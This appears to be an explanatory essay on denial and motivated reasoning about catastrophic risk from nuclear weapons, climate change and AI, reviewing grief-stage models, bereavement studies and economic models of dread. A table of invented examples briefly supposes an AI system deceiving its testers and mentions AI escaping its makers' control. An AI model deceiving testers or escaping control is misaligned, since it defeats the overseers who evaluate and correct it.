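# Denial and motivated reasoning about catastrophic technological risk: the evidence from nuclear weapons, climate change and AI

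## What do "denial" and "motivated reasoning" mean, and how do they differ from honest disagreement?

People who warn of a catastrophe from nuclear weapons, climate change or artificial intelligence (AI) often meet disbelief and often explain it as denial, meaning that listeners reject the warning because it frightens them or because accepting it would mean giving something up. Psychologists use the related term motivated reasoning for handling evidence in a way that serves a desired conclusion rather than accuracy. Both terms concern how a person came to a belief, which an observer can rarely see.

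A case from Florida shows how hard it can be to tell motivated reasoning from honest disagreement. In 2017 many residents stayed at home despite advice to evacuate ahead of a hurricane. Long and colleagues matched smartphone location data with the results of the 2016 presidential election and found that residents of Republican-leaning precincts were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to follow the advice than residents of Democratic-leaning ones. Earlier hurricanes had produced no such gap. Bayes, Druckman and Molden (2026), in *Motivated Reasoning and Political Polarization in Opinions about Extreme Weather*, read the gap as a sign that people judge a warning by how well it fits what they already want to think. But the residents who stayed may have lost trust in the people who issued the warning, and so found it weak. The location data fit either explanation because they show where people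 went but not why.

### Denial

The term "denial" comes from psychoanalysis. Sigmund Freud used the German word *Verleugnung*, which translators render as "disavowal" or "denial". The encyclopedia entry *Disavowal* defines it as rejecting the reality of a perception because of its potentially traumatic associations. Freud's early examples were small boys who would not accept the physical differences they saw between the sexes.

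His daughter Anna Freud (1936) argued in *The ego and the mechanisms of defence* that denial wards off painful impressions from outside, much as repression wards off forbidden impulses from within. One of her patients, a little boy who envied grown men, carried a hat, a cap or a rucksack as proof of his own masculinity. Later a pencil in his pocket was enough, but he had attacks of anxiety if he lost it. She thought that people normally give up this defence as they mature, because it is incompatible with a working ability to test reality, and that adults return to it only when that ability has broken down, as in psychosis. She also distinguished denial from avoidance, since an older child who can walk away from a painful sight does not need to deny it. By her standard, an adult who leaves a report on nuclear war unopened is avoiding something, and one who reads it and shrugs is probably not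 in denial.

Everyday use is much looser. The sociologist Stanley Cohen (2001), in *States of Denial*, tried to put it in some order. Cohen grew up in South Africa under apartheid and later lived in Israel, and he wanted to know what people do with their knowledge of other people's suffering. He sorted denials by what exactly a person rejects:

- **Literal denial** rejects the fact.
- **Interpretive denial** accepts the fact but gives it a different meaning.
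- **Implicatory denial** accepts both the fact and its usual meaning, but not what they call for.

Cohen had met all of these kinds of denial in the early 1990s, when he worked on a report about the torture of Palestinian detainees. Some people responded that the torture did not happen. Others conceded that something happened but would not call it torture, or argued that it was morally justified.

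The scheme also applies to technological dangers. The war-game language in the nuclear column is Cohen's own example, from his remarks on the arms race. The other examples are invented.

| | Nuclear weapons | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | A minister insists that an accidental launch cannot happen. | A farmer says that the climate is not warming. | An engineer says that no AI system could escape its makers' control. |
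| Interpretive | A planner talks about the destruction of cities as a move in a game. | A farmer agrees that the climate is warming but calls it a natural cycle. | An engineer agrees that a system deceived its testers but calls it an ordinary software bug. |
| Implicatory | A minister accepts that a war would kill hundreds of millions and never raises the matter. | A farmer accepts that emissions are dangerous and says that one country's cuts make no difference. | An engineer accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe and goes on building it because a rival would. |

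A person could say or do any of these things in good faith. Cohen accepted that a denial may be a lie, may come from someone who half knows the truth, or may be correct. Implicatory denial is the hardest kind to identify, because doing nothing is sensible when nothing useful can be done. Cohen judged inaction differently when a person knows what to do, has the means to do it and runs no risk. Few citizens who hear about a nuclear arsenal are in that position.

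Cohen also noticed the paradox that anyone who calls "I didn't know" a denial has to assume that the speaker did know. A workable definition has to make such assumptions explicit. Here, denial means refusing or failing to accept something one has good reason to believe, because accepting it would be painful or against one's interests. This is narrower than Cohen's usage, which includes plain lies and denials that are true. Diagnosing denial in this sense is hard, because it requires evidence that the danger was real enough for the sceptic to have good reason to believe the warning, as well as evidence of why the sceptic didn't accept it.

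### Motivated reasoning

Psychologists long assumed that people can believe things because they want to. In the 1970s, critics pointed out that every experiment on the subject could be explained without motivation. People who drew flattering conclusions about themselves might have found those conclusions more plausible given what they already believed. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the social psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) responded by proposing a mechanism by which motivation could affect people's beliefs.

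Kunda distinguished between an accuracy goal, which is to reach the true conclusion, whatever it is, and a directional goal, which is to reach a particular conclusion. Both goals affect reasoning by influencing which memories, beliefs and rules of inference come to mind. People with an accuracy goal use the ones they think most appropriate, while people with a directional goal use the ones most likely to lead to the conclusion they want.

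In one experiment Kunda reviewed, people judged guilt in a simulated murder trial. Those who expected to have to justify their verdict were less biased towards the evidence presented first, but only if they were told before seeing the evidence. This suggests that the instruction changed how they took the evidence in. Kunda and her colleagues also studied directional goals, by leading some people to think that introversion is desirable and others to think that extraversion is. People in the introversion group were quicker to recall times they had been introverted and slower to recall times they had been extraverted.

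Extraverts who heard that introversion was an advantage shifted their view of themselves a little, but they still rated themselves as far more extraverted than introverts did. Kunda concluded that people believe what they want to believe only as far as they can build a case that might persuade a neutral observer. They do not notice that their search of memory was one-sided, so they keep what other psychologists had named an "illusion of objectivity". Sincerity is therefore poor evidence of good reasoning, because a person with a directional goal can feel just as fair-minded as a person without one.

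Bayes and colleagues list three ways people usually come to believe what they want to believe. First, they choose information selectively. In a simulated Google search, for example, conservative Republicans avoided an article on climate change more than liberal Democrats did. Second, they judge evidence by whether it is welcome. Supporters of both American parties rated the same argument about oil drilling as weaker when it carried the other party's name. Third, they scrutinize unwelcome evidence more closely, looking for flaws and counterarguments that they would not look for in welcome evidence.

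The evidence for these habits is uneven. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller's 2025 review of the field, *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, found only a small tendency to remember welcome information better. On average, people prefer to read things they agree with, but the results vary a good deal between studies, perhaps because people sometimes want to know how the other side sees the world. The clearest findings are about how people evaluate evidence they are shown.

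Hutmacher and colleagues also say that motivated reasoning is most common when the evidence is ambiguous, and that it is hard to sustain when experience quickly contradicts it. A mediocre runner who believes they have great talent, for example, soon gets results that show otherwise. Warnings about an unprecedented catastrophe rest on ambiguous evidence and can rarely be tested quickly, so they seem likely to prompt motivated reasoning. This applies to believers as well as sceptics. A directional goal is any wish about the answer, and a person can wish for a danger to be real, for instance because their friends all think it is.

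Denial and motivated reasoning therefore overlap but differ. Denial is a refusal to accept something, and motivated reasoning is one way people come to refuse. They can also do so with little or no reasoning, by avoiding the subject.

### Lying, ignorance and indifference

People sometimes reject a warning without deceiving themselves. In strategic denial, a person publicly rejects a claim they privately accept, in order to gain something. For example, a manufacturer might say a product is safe while knowing it is dangerous. Cohen thought that most political denial was of this sort, calculated and fairly transparent, and that explaining it seldom required subtle psychology.

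Ignorance differs from denial because an ignorant person has never met the evidence or never understood it. The boundary is not always clear, because people can arrange to stay ignorant. Cohen compares this to taking another street to avoid seeing beggars. An indifferent person knows the facts and does not care. To an observer, indifference looks much like implicatory denial, and both can look like the silence of someone who cares a great deal but thinks nothing can be done.

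### The identification problem

The distinction that matters most for disputes about catastrophe is the one between motivated reasoning and honest disagreement, and it is also the hardest to draw. A small calculation shows why. It uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio states how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

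Suppose Ana and Ben both put the chance of some disaster at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. They hear the same warning from the same expert. Ana thinks the expert would sound the alarm 90% of the time if the disaster were coming and 15% of the time if it were not. Her likelihood ratio is 90/15, or 6, so her odds become 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. Ben thinks the expert sounds the alarm about nearly everything, 90% of the time when there is danger and 75% when there is none. His ratio is 90/75, or 1.2, so his odds become 1.2 to 9, a probability of about 12%.

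Neither of them has made a mistake. But Ana has quadrupled her estimate, so Ben seems to her unable to accept bad news, and he may think she is easily frightened. More evidence may not bring their estimates closer together. After three such warnings from unconnected experts whom they rate in the same way, Ana is at 96% and Ben at 16%.

Carl also starts at 10%. At first he trusts the expert as much as Ana does, but he sees that this would take him to 40%, which he finds unbearable. He looks for reasons to doubt the expert, finds an old forecast that failed, and settles on a ratio of 1.2. He ends at 12%, like Ben, and gives the same reason, which he believes. The identification problem is that motivated reasoning can produce the same behaviour as honest updating with different prior beliefs or different trust.

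The political scientist Andrew Little proved a general result of this kind in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*. Little modelled people who care about accuracy but also favour a conclusion. Each of them has what he calls a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an unbiased person who would hold the same beliefs whatever evidence they both saw. For example, someone who starts with Ana's information, but whose dread always shrinks the odds of disaster to a fifth of what they should be, would report about 2% before the warning and 12% after it. An unbiased person who began at 2% and trusted the expert as much as Ana does would report the same figures. In such a model, we cannot tell which of two camps is biased by comparing how they respond to the same news. The result does not clear sceptics of bias, though, because beliefs that fit Bayes' rule may still have a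 motive behind them.

Researchers have found some ways to distinguish the effect of wishes from that of prior beliefs, mostly by controlling the information people receive. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) describes a design in which participants estimate a quantity, giving a figure they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. They then receive a message that the true value is higher, or that it is lower. Either message should seem equally credible to them, but people put more trust in the one they would like to be true. Hutmacher and colleagues report a study that measured participants' wishes and prior beliefs separately before they judged a piece of research. Both affected the judgement. At least in experiments, then, wishes have some effect of their own, although they are hard to separate from beliefs because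 people often wish for what they already believe.

Little and Nunnari's own test for motivated reasoning varies the order in which people receive information. Under Bayes' rule, order does not affect the conclusion, because the likelihood ratios multiply. Order can matter when people have a motive, because the motive can bias only how they interpret what they learn after acquiring it. In the first experiment, participants considered real American ballot propositions and learned which party's politicians supported them, either before or after reading the arguments. Endorsements from their own party swayed participants strongly, but no more when they came first, which fits people who treat their party's view as useful information. In the second experiment, participants were randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposition. Among those who learned their side after reading the information,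 people assigned to argue in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than people assigned to argue against. The difference was nearly 12% among those who knew their side from the start.

So having to argue a side seems to have biased how people read the evidence, while party loyalty alone did not. That should worry anyone who debates these dangers in public, on either side. But the experiments used ordinary propositions with supporters in both parties, and no participant had to risk their livelihood or contemplate their own death to change their mind.

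## Do people go through stages of denial and grief when they learn of a catastrophe?

In *On Death and Dying* (1969), the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross proposed that dying people go through five stages: denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. She based the model on interviews with terminally ill patients, and it became the best-known account of how people respond to learning that they are dying. Writers on climate change and AI have since used it to explain how the public responds to warnings. In their view, people who dismiss a warning have not yet taken in the terrible news.

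The explanation works only if people who face a loss go through something like these stages, and if hearing a forecast of catastrophe resembles facing a loss. Psychologists have tested whether bereaved people go through the stages, with mixed results. Writers who apply the stages to climate change and AI rely on analogy.

### From dying patients to bereaved families

Kübler-Ross based her model on what her patients told her. Avis, Stroebe and Schut (2021), in *Stages of Grief Portrayed on the Internet*, trace how it then spread. Her 1969 book had a chapter on the patient's family, but she did not devote a book to bereavement until *On Grief and Grieving* (2005), written with David Kessler. By then she had loosened the model a good deal. She and Kessler wrote that the stages "are not stops on some linear timeline in grief" and that not everyone goes through all of them.

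Critics object that Kübler-Ross's interviews with dying people cannot show what bereaved people feel. But the psychiatrists John Bowlby and Colin Murray Parkes had proposed stages for bereavement itself. *Good Grief* (2007), an article on the palliative care blog Pallimed, lists these in order as numbness, yearning and searching, disorganisation and despair, and reorganisation. Researchers later combined them with Kübler-Ross's stages into a sequence of disbelief, yearning, anger, depression and acceptance. This sequence omits bargaining, which survivors do not generally go through, according to Open to Hope's *Most people’s anguish eases after six months*. The main test of "the five stages" used the combined sequence, so it was not quite a test of Kübler-Ross's own.

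### The Connecticut study

When Maciejewski, Zhang and colleagues (2007) published *An empirical examination of the stage theory of grief*, medical schools were still teaching the theory and, the researchers said, nobody had tested it empirically. They used data from 233 bereaved people in Connecticut, collected between 2000 and 2003. Participants reported how often they felt disbelief, yearning, anger, depression and acceptance of the death, from 1 month to 24 months after it. A score of 1 meant less than once a month and a score of 5 meant several times a day. Psychiatric News gave these average scores:

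| | 1 to 6 months after the death | 12 to 24 months after |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 4.11 | 4.70 |
| Yearning | 3.77 | 2.64 |
| Depression | 2.29 | 1.80 |
| Disbelief | 2.27 | 1.61 |
| Anger | 1.87 | 1.55 |

Acceptance was the most common response from the start. Yearning was the most common painful feeling throughout, and disbelief was fairly rare even in the early months. If each stage dominated in its turn, disbelief would instead top the first column and acceptance would be near the bottom.

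The researchers then rescaled the scores so that each feeling ran from 0 to 1. The usual way to do this is:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

Suppose disbelief falls from 2.4 to 1.6 over two years, while yearning climbs to 3.9 and later falls to 2.5. After rescaling, each has a high point of 1 and a low point of 0. The graph then shows when each feeling was strongest, but no longer shows that yearning was always more common than disbelief. On this measure, the feelings followed the order stage theory predicts: disbelief was highest at 1 month, yearning at 4 months, anger at 5 and depression at 6, while acceptance rose to the end.

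Supporters and critics of stage theory can therefore both cite the study. The unscaled scores contradict the claim that people are mostly in denial at first and reach acceptance last. The rescaled curves support the weaker claim that the feelings peak in a set order, however faint they are. Press coverage split the same way within days. The Los Angeles Times ran the headline *Yale study confirms validity of long-held 5 stages of grieving* (2007), while Patient Care told doctors in *Grief Following Death in the Family Ebbs in Six Months* that the investigators had "debunked" stage theory. Holly Prigerson, one of the investigators, told Psychiatric News that the results "both confirm and disconfirm the stage theory of grief".

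Prigerson also said that the odds of the feelings peaking in this order by chance were minuscule. Five feelings can peak in 120 orders, so the chance would be less than 1% if all were equally likely. They aren't, because anyone would expect acceptance to be highest at the end and disbelief to fade from the beginning, with or without a theory of stages. That leaves only the order of yearning, anger and depression to explain, and those three can fall in six orders. Their peaks were a month apart, in a study that interviewed each person at most three times, beginning on average 6.3 months after the death. The researchers also interviewed nobody in the first month, so they would have missed disbelief that lasted only a few days, and the "peak" of disbelief at one month is their earliest reading.

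Another problem is that the curves are averages. Suppose one widow feels only disbelief, in the first month, another feels only yearning, in the fourth, and a third feels only anger, in the fifth. Their average scores would peak in the order disbelief, yearning, anger, although none of them went through a sequence. Prigerson told the Los Angeles Times that most people do follow the pattern, but average curves cannot show this.

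About 84% of the participants had lost a husband or wife, 97% were white and 71% were women. The researchers left out anyone whose relative had died by suicide or murder, and anyone with a severe and lasting form of grief. Prigerson thought acceptance was so common because most participants were older widows who had had time to prepare. Participants who had known for at least six months that their relative was dying reported more acceptance after the death. After the paper came out, parents of murdered children told her they were dismayed by the finding about acceptance, and she agreed that their grief was likely to differ.

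Holland and Neimeyer (2010), in *An examination of stage theory of grief*, asked a broader, ethnically diverse sample of young adults about the same five feelings, including 441 who had lost someone to natural causes and 173 to violence. They found limited support for the stages. Distress rose again and acceptance fell as the second anniversary of the death approached, which does not fit a steady progression towards acceptance. How far people had made sense of the death predicted their feelings much better than how long ago it had happened. FORRT's public register of replications, in its entry *An Empirical Examination of the Stage Theory of Grief*, lists this as the only replication of the Connecticut study and classes its outcome as mixed.

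### Do most people grieve in the same way?

The psychologist George Bonanno and his colleagues took a different approach, which was to begin before the loss. They had access to a survey of 1,532 married people in the Detroit area, 205 of whom lost their spouse during the seven years it ran. The survey team had interviewed these people about three years before the death, on average, and did so again 6 and 18 months after it. In *Resilience to Loss and Chronic Grief*, Bonanno, Wortman and colleagues (2002) identified five patterns:

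- **Common grief:** distress rises after the death and then subsides.
- **Chronic grief:** distress rises after the death and stays high.
- **Chronic depression:** the person was depressed before the death and remains so.
- **Improvement:** the person was depressed before the death and feels better after it.
- **Resilience:** distress is low throughout.

Common grief, the pattern closest to the popular idea of working through a loss, was fairly rare. Resilience was the most frequent pattern, at 45% according to slides on the research that the University of Nebraska (2021) has put online. Without the interviews from before the death, a researcher would probably have blamed grief for the chronically depressed people's depression.

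Other studies found much higher or lower shares of resilient people. The review *The Psychobiology of Bereavement and Health* cites a figure of 66% from later work by Bonanno's group. But *Psychosocial resilience surrounding age-typical losses among older adults in Sweden*, which tracked life satisfaction over 25 years, found that only about a third of people showed a resilient response and 46% were in steady decline. Results depend on what researchers measure and for how long. Still, all these studies found several distinct courses, and none that nearly everyone followed.

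In *Trajectories of prolonged grief one to six years after a natural disaster*, a study of bereaved people, disbelief also looks less like an early phase that everyone goes through and more like a sign that someone is doing badly. At every interview, the resilient group reported less disbelief and more acceptance than people who recovered slowly or not at all. Those with chronic grief still reported the most disbelief at the last interview.

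Many people who know they have suffered a loss show little distress, so calm alone does not show that someone is in denial. A widower who sleeps well may simply be coping, and so may a person who reads a frightening forecast about AI and goes on with the day. But when Venuleo, Rollo and Nogueira surveyed 233 Italian teachers, health and social workers and members of the public for *Misconceptions on Grief and Bereaved People's Needs* (2026), 62% agreed that people who do not become depressed after a death are probably denying their true feelings.

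### Why the stages remain popular

In the same survey, 95% of participants agreed that grief goes through a predictable series of stages from denial to acceptance, but the sample was small and recruited through the interviewers' own contacts. In an American survey that Avis and colleagues cite, 30% of the public thought the statement definitely true and another 38% thought it probably true. Mental health professionals were more sceptical, but nearly half still agreed.

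Avis and colleagues also searched Google in English and Dutch for terms a bereaved person might use, such as "help with grief", and found that 44 of 72 websites described the five stages. Half of those 44 presented the stages as fact, and only four mentioned the lack of research behind them. More than half warned that the stages might not come in order, but the researchers thought this did little good, because readers would still think everyone goes through them. They worry that mourners who feel something else will think they are grieving wrongly, and that friends and doctors will agree.

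Stage theories may appeal to people partly because of the story they tell. They "impose order on chaos, offer predictability over uncertainty, and optimism over despair", the social psychologist Carol Tavris told Scientific American. Campaigners who meet disbelief have an extra reason to like the five-stage version, since it places them at the final stage, which everyone else has yet to reach.

### From grief to climate change

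Psychologists writing about nuclear war had mostly described numbness and despair. A climate scientist, Steven Running of the University of Montana, brought Kübler-Ross's five stages of grief into arguments about technological danger. Running was a lead author for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, and was giving public lectures almost every week. The range of emotion in his audiences puzzled him, and he used the five stages to sort their reactions in a two-page essay, *The 5 Stages of Climate Grief* (Running, 2007).

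In this scheme, people in denial do not believe that the earth is warming or that humans are the cause. Angry people send hate mail, and one called Running a "bloviating idiot". Bargainers concede the warming but say it won't be so bad. Running granted them that milder winters had cut heating needs in his home town of Missoula by about 9% since 1950, but complained that they ignored droughts and wildfires. Depressed people think the task is impossible, and Running admitted that he sank back into this stage on bad days. People in acceptance acknowledge the facts calmly and work on cutting emissions.

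Running offered this as an analogy and acknowledged that it was imperfect, since many people jumped straight from denial to depression. He also wrote that most people "rightfully started" in denial, until they met convincing evidence. But a person who rightly withholds belief until the evidence is convincing is not in denial. Running reported that opinion polls showed far fewer people in denial after the panel's latest assessment, but honest updating on new evidence would also produce that change.

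Eighteen years later, Baselt, Erber and colleagues (2025) tried to turn the analogy into a framework. In *From Denial to Acceptance*, they set out to show that the five stages capture how people respond emotionally to climate change, and to recommend ways of communicating with people at each stage. They used academic papers, reports, media coverage, statements by activists and politicians, and documents from a climate adaptation project in the Alps, but collected no new data and had no sample of people. They searched for this material with terms that included "climate denial", "anger", "bargaining", "depression", "acceptance" and "Kübler-Ross". They then sorted what they found into the five stages, and if an excerpt fitted several, they chose the one that matched its dominant tone.

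Probably no result could have counted against the model. The researchers chose material for its relevance to the stages, so they were unlikely to find reactions that fitted none of them. They did not follow anyone over time, so they could not have seen anyone skip a stage or go through the stages in reverse. The order seemed wrong for climate change, because people negotiate constructively after a period of despair, so the researchers added a second kind of bargaining after depression. They acknowledge that their practical examples illustrate the framework but do not validate it.

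Their category of denial is also very broad. It includes the belief that economic growth or national security matters more than climate change, which may be a considered judgement about priorities. It also includes, as "scientific denial", the weak response to measurements of rising carbon dioxide in the 1960s and 1970s. They attribute that response partly to scientific uncertainty and a short-term cooling trend, which would have been reasonable grounds for doubt at the time.

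A better test would borrow Bonanno's design and measure people's beliefs and feelings before they heard a warning and several times afterwards. The results would count against the stage model if most people never went through disbelief, or if they moved from disbelief to action as soon as the evidence improved. A comparison group could hear an equally frightening warning about a danger that experts had already ruled out. If that group reacted with the same disbelief, irritation and bargaining, researchers could not use the stages to tell whether people were resisting the truth.

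### From grief to AI

Two essays titled *The Five Stages Of AI Grief* apply the stages to AI, and in both the loss is something other than human survival. In his 2024 essay, the philosopher of technology Benjamin Bratton wrote about a loss of self-image. Freud had described the discoveries of Copernicus and Darwin as blows to humanity's sense of its special place, and Bratton thinks AI is another, because it suggests that intelligence is not unique to people. In his scheme, denial is calling AI hype, mere statistics or glorified autocomplete; anger is treating it as an enemy to resist; and bargaining is trying to control it through regulation or align it with human values.

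Bratton puts those who warn that AI may cause human extinction under depression, the stage usually listed just before acceptance. Many of the people who call their critics' disbelief a stage of grief would fall into this category. Bratton says that each position contains some truth and some self-deception, and that sceptics have often improved the field's understanding of what AI can and cannot do. He does not claim that people who warn of extinction are mistaken because they are grieving. The stages come in no particular order, and he calls his list "mere typology", not a psychological diagnosis. He does not consider even acceptance necessarily better than the rest, and he describes his own view as "non-grief".

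In *The Five Stages of AI Grief*, the economist Dani Rodrik (2026) describes his own reactions to AI as stages of grief. At first he found it easy to deny that AI would change much, because it seemed little more than a glorified search engine. AI-written student essays and invented court cases in lawyers' briefs then made him angry. When the systems improved, he bargained, telling himself that machines would only carry out what people imagined. To test this, he asked a chatbot to advise the White House on a shortage of carers. It produced a memo with costings, and when he asked for bolder ideas, it suggested a national corps of young people to look after the old. Then it turned one of his manuscripts into a comedy routine that made him laugh. He became depressed at the thought that human thinking would no longer be distinct from machine work and would be needed less each day.

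Rodrik changed his mind as the technology changed, whereas a terminal diagnosis stays the same while the patient comes to terms with it. He had good reason to think that early chatbots would not amount to much, and he says the errors that annoyed him were good reasons to be angry. An unbiased observer who revised a forecast every time AI improved could have gone through the same opinions in the same order.

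The four works agree on the names of the stages and on little else:

| | What people stand to lose | Denial | Bargaining | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | A stable climate and a familiar way of life | Rejecting the evidence for human-caused warming | Saying that warming will be mild or pleasant | Working to cut emissions |
| Baselt and colleagues | A healthy planet | Anything from rejecting the science to putting other problems first | Green consumerism, or constructive negotiation after despair | Adapting and taking part in climate action |
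| Bratton | The belief that intelligence is uniquely human | Calling AI hype or mere statistics | Regulating AI and aligning it with human values | Seeing machine intelligence as the outcome of a long evolution |
| Rodrik | The distinctness of human thought, and the need for it | Expecting AI to have little impact | Leaving execution to AI and imagination to people | Ceding too much to AI, which he rejects |

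Running classes trying to control the danger through policy as acceptance, while Bratton classes it as bargaining. A person who campaigns for laws on both emissions and AI would therefore be at two different stages at once, even though the behaviour is much the same. The label depends on whether the writer already thinks the danger can be controlled.

### Where the comparison with dying patients fails

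Kübler-Ross's patients had a nearly certain diagnosis that concerned them personally. In an interview for Scientific American's *Are We Feeling Collective Grief Over Climate Change?*, the psychiatrist and climate activist Lise Van Susteren said that the model describes people who hear devastating news, feel extremely vulnerable and know there is essentially no escape, and that most people are not in that position with climate change. Even a good forecast leaves room for reasonable doubt. If experts put the chance of a disaster at 10%, a listener who says it probably won't happen agrees with them.

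Van Susteren nonetheless had no doubt that everyone is deeply anxious about climate change "on some level", including those who deny it. This claim can't be refuted, because anyone who shows no anxiety can be said to have it at a deeper level. The bereavement studies are a reason for caution, because they found that many people who had suffered a real loss were not very distressed.

A public also differs from a single patient because it includes people who have studied the evidence, people who have heard one alarming sentence about it, and people who would gain from the change that others dread. Running saw an "obvious flaw" in his analogy: many people simply ignore global warming, whereas nobody can ignore their own cancer. Even a steady shift in the polls from disbelief to concern need not mean that anyone went through stages, because young people who were always concerned may have replaced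 older people who never were. Climate sceptics have also changed their public arguments over the years, but campaigners may choose new arguments for reasons unrelated to grief.

The acceptance stage raises the most practical difficulty. Coming to terms with death may be the best outcome left for a patient whom no treatment can save, but accepting an avoidable disaster would be a failure. When Scientific American put the idea of collective grief to the climate scientist James Hansen, he objected that the model assumes the consequences are inevitable, when the tragedy is that they are avoidable. Rodrik also stops following the model at acceptance, because the uses of AI, unlike a terminal illness, are within human control. Running kept the term "acceptance" but used it to mean a decision to fight the disease.

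The change also affects how one should treat people in denial. Baselt and colleagues note that Kübler-Ross regarded denial as a buffer that gives patients time, and that she advised carers to respect it and not hurry them. That advice is kind at a deathbed, where little depends on how quickly the patient accepts that they are dying. But someone who thinks a catastrophe can still be prevented is unlikely to want to follow it, and most of Baselt and colleagues' recommendations are about helping people to move on.

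Finally, the model assumes that the warning is true. If a preacher announced that the world would end in June, his neighbours might laugh at him, then lose their temper when he kept knocking, and one might promise to come to church more often, just in case. An observer could label these reactions denial, anger and bargaining even though the prediction was false. People reject both true and false warnings, but they probably reject false ones more often. Suppose, for illustration, that listeners reject 60% of true warnings and 80% of false ones. Learning that they had rejected a warning would then lower a 10% estimate of the danger to about 8%. To use disbelief as evidence for a warning, someone would have to show that people reject true warnings more often than false ones.

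### Are the stages only a vocabulary?

Defenders of the model answer most of these criticisms by saying they never meant it so literally. Kübler-Ross and Kessler denied that the stages were a timeline, Running called his version an analogy, and Bratton calls his a typology. On this view, the stages are names for feelings that people do have, such as fury about climate policy or despair about AI. It may comfort a person in despair to learn that a climate scientist who lectures on climate change every week has felt the same.

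The names do work in this modest way, but using them only as labels gives up most of what made the model useful in an argument. If the stages have no set sequence, there is no reason to expect a sceptic to become angry next or to come round in the end. Calling someone's reaction "bargaining" describes it but doesn't explain it unless the model also supplies a mechanism. Advice tailored to each stage has no basis without evidence that people pass through stages. Two grief counsellors whom Avis and colleagues quote compare the model with the life of a butterfly. A caterpillar cannot skip being a pupa, and they argue that if a mourner can skip any stage or take the stages in any order, the word "stage" no longer fits.

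"Denial" is also a loaded word, even when the stages are used only as vocabulary, because saying that someone is in denial about a danger assumes the danger is real. People can be angry or depressed about a danger that doesn't exist. A writer who only wants to name a feeling could use "disbelief", as the Connecticut researchers did.

### An alternative without a fixed order

Panu Pihkala, who studies environmental emotions at the University of Helsinki, proposed the main alternative to stage models for ecological grief in *The Process of Eco-Anxiety and Ecological Grief* (2022). He did so partly because he thought stage models gave the false impression that people move in a straight line. His model does have a rough chronology. People begin by not knowing about the ecological crisis, or half knowing, and may then go through an awakening and some degree of shock. But in the longest part, which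 he calls coping and changing, three activities go on side by side: taking action, grieving (along with other emotions), and distancing oneself from the problem. Trouble with any one of them makes it harder to adjust. Someone who acts constantly and never rests may burn out. Even people who adjust well go on doing all three.

This resembles a newer theory of bereavement, the dual process model, which Venuleo and colleagues recommend in place of the stages. In that model, mourners move back and forth between facing the loss and getting on with practical life. Time away from grief is part of healthy coping, and difficulties arise when mourners get stuck on one side.

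The most useful part of Pihkala's model for judging accusations of denial is his treatment of distance, which includes both self-care and a harmful refusal to face the crisis. A woman who stops reading climate news for a month could be doing either, and an observer would need to know what she believes during that month and what she does afterwards to tell which. In the five-stage model, by contrast, turning away tends to look like a failure to progress.

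Pihkala built the model from a review of existing literature, not by following people over time, so it too is untested. It also describes people who have come to believe in the ecological crisis much better than people who have considered the evidence and disagree. Its starting point, "unknowing", assumes that there is something to know. For climate change, a very large body of evidence supports that assumption. Anyone adapting the model to AI catastrophe would have to make a separate case for the danger before treating people's doubts as an early phase of grief.

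## Can fear of a danger make people believe that it is small?

The grief models assume that people reject frightening news to spare themselves pain. Economists have tried to work out when doing so would make people better off. Their usual theory implies that it never would, because it treats a belief only as a guide to decisions, and an accurate guide is never worse than a false one. Molnar and Loewenstein, in *Thoughts and Players*, trace an older view, which some economists have revived, that beliefs about the future also give pleasure and pain directly. If so, an accurate belief makes people who live with a danger anxious, and a mistaken one might suit them better.

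### Workers who think a dangerous job is safe

George Akerlof and William Dickens built an early model of this kind in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982). Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash, such as "I am sensible" and "I work in a dangerous place". In the model, workers choose between a safe job and a hazardous one that pays more. Those who take the hazardous job feel better if they persuade themselves that it is safe. Later, protective equipment goes on sale at a price worth paying, but the workers who now believe the job is safe do not buy it. Akerlof and Dickens concluded that a law requiring the equipment could make the workers better off.

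Evidence from real workplaces supports this only in part. In *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (1984), Kip Viscusi and Charles O'Connor asked chemical workers to imagine handling a new substance and showed them its warning label. Workers who saw a label for asbestos or TNT raised their estimate of the danger and wanted more pay, as an unbiased person would. But they had not yet taken the new job, so they had no decision to justify to themselves.

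*Risk Perception, Dread, and the Value of Statistical Life* (Singleton, 2024) compared workers' reports of their exposure to death on the job with the actual death rates in their occupations. Among workers who had not finished high school, the two were almost unrelated, which fits the idea that people in dangerous jobs underestimate the risk. Among more educated workers, the two matched best for deaths from harmful substances, a hazard that people particularly dread. If dread made people deny a danger, the match should have been worst for those deaths. The result for less educated workers could also arise without denial, since people who already think a job is safe are more likely to take it.

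*Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) made the idea more general. In its model, people enjoy looking forward to a good future, so optimism makes them happier now but leads them to worse decisions. They end up with the beliefs that give them the most happiness over their whole lives. These beliefs are usually a little too optimistic, because a small amount of excess optimism brings real comfort and does very little harm. Beliefs should also be less accurate when mistakes do little harm.

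### A worked example

A simple calculation in the spirit of the two papers shows why. It is an illustration and comes from neither of them. Suppose the evidence puts the risk of some disaster at p, and a person believes it is q. Dread costs the person D × q, so a higher belief hurts more. Being wrong costs (k/2)(q − p)², where k measures how much harm a mistaken belief does to the person who holds it. The total is:

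cost = Dq + (k/2)(q − p)²

The cost is lowest where lowering q a little further would save exactly as much dread as it would add in the cost of error. That happens at:

q = p − D/k

or at zero, if the formula gives a negative number. With p = 0.10, D = 1 and k = 20, the least costly belief is 0.10 − 0.05, or 5%. Moving from 10% to 9% saves 0.01 in dread and costs only 0.001 in error. Each further step costs more than the one before. Moving from 6% to 5% is still just worthwhile, at a cost of 0.009, but moving from 5% to 4% would cost 0.011.

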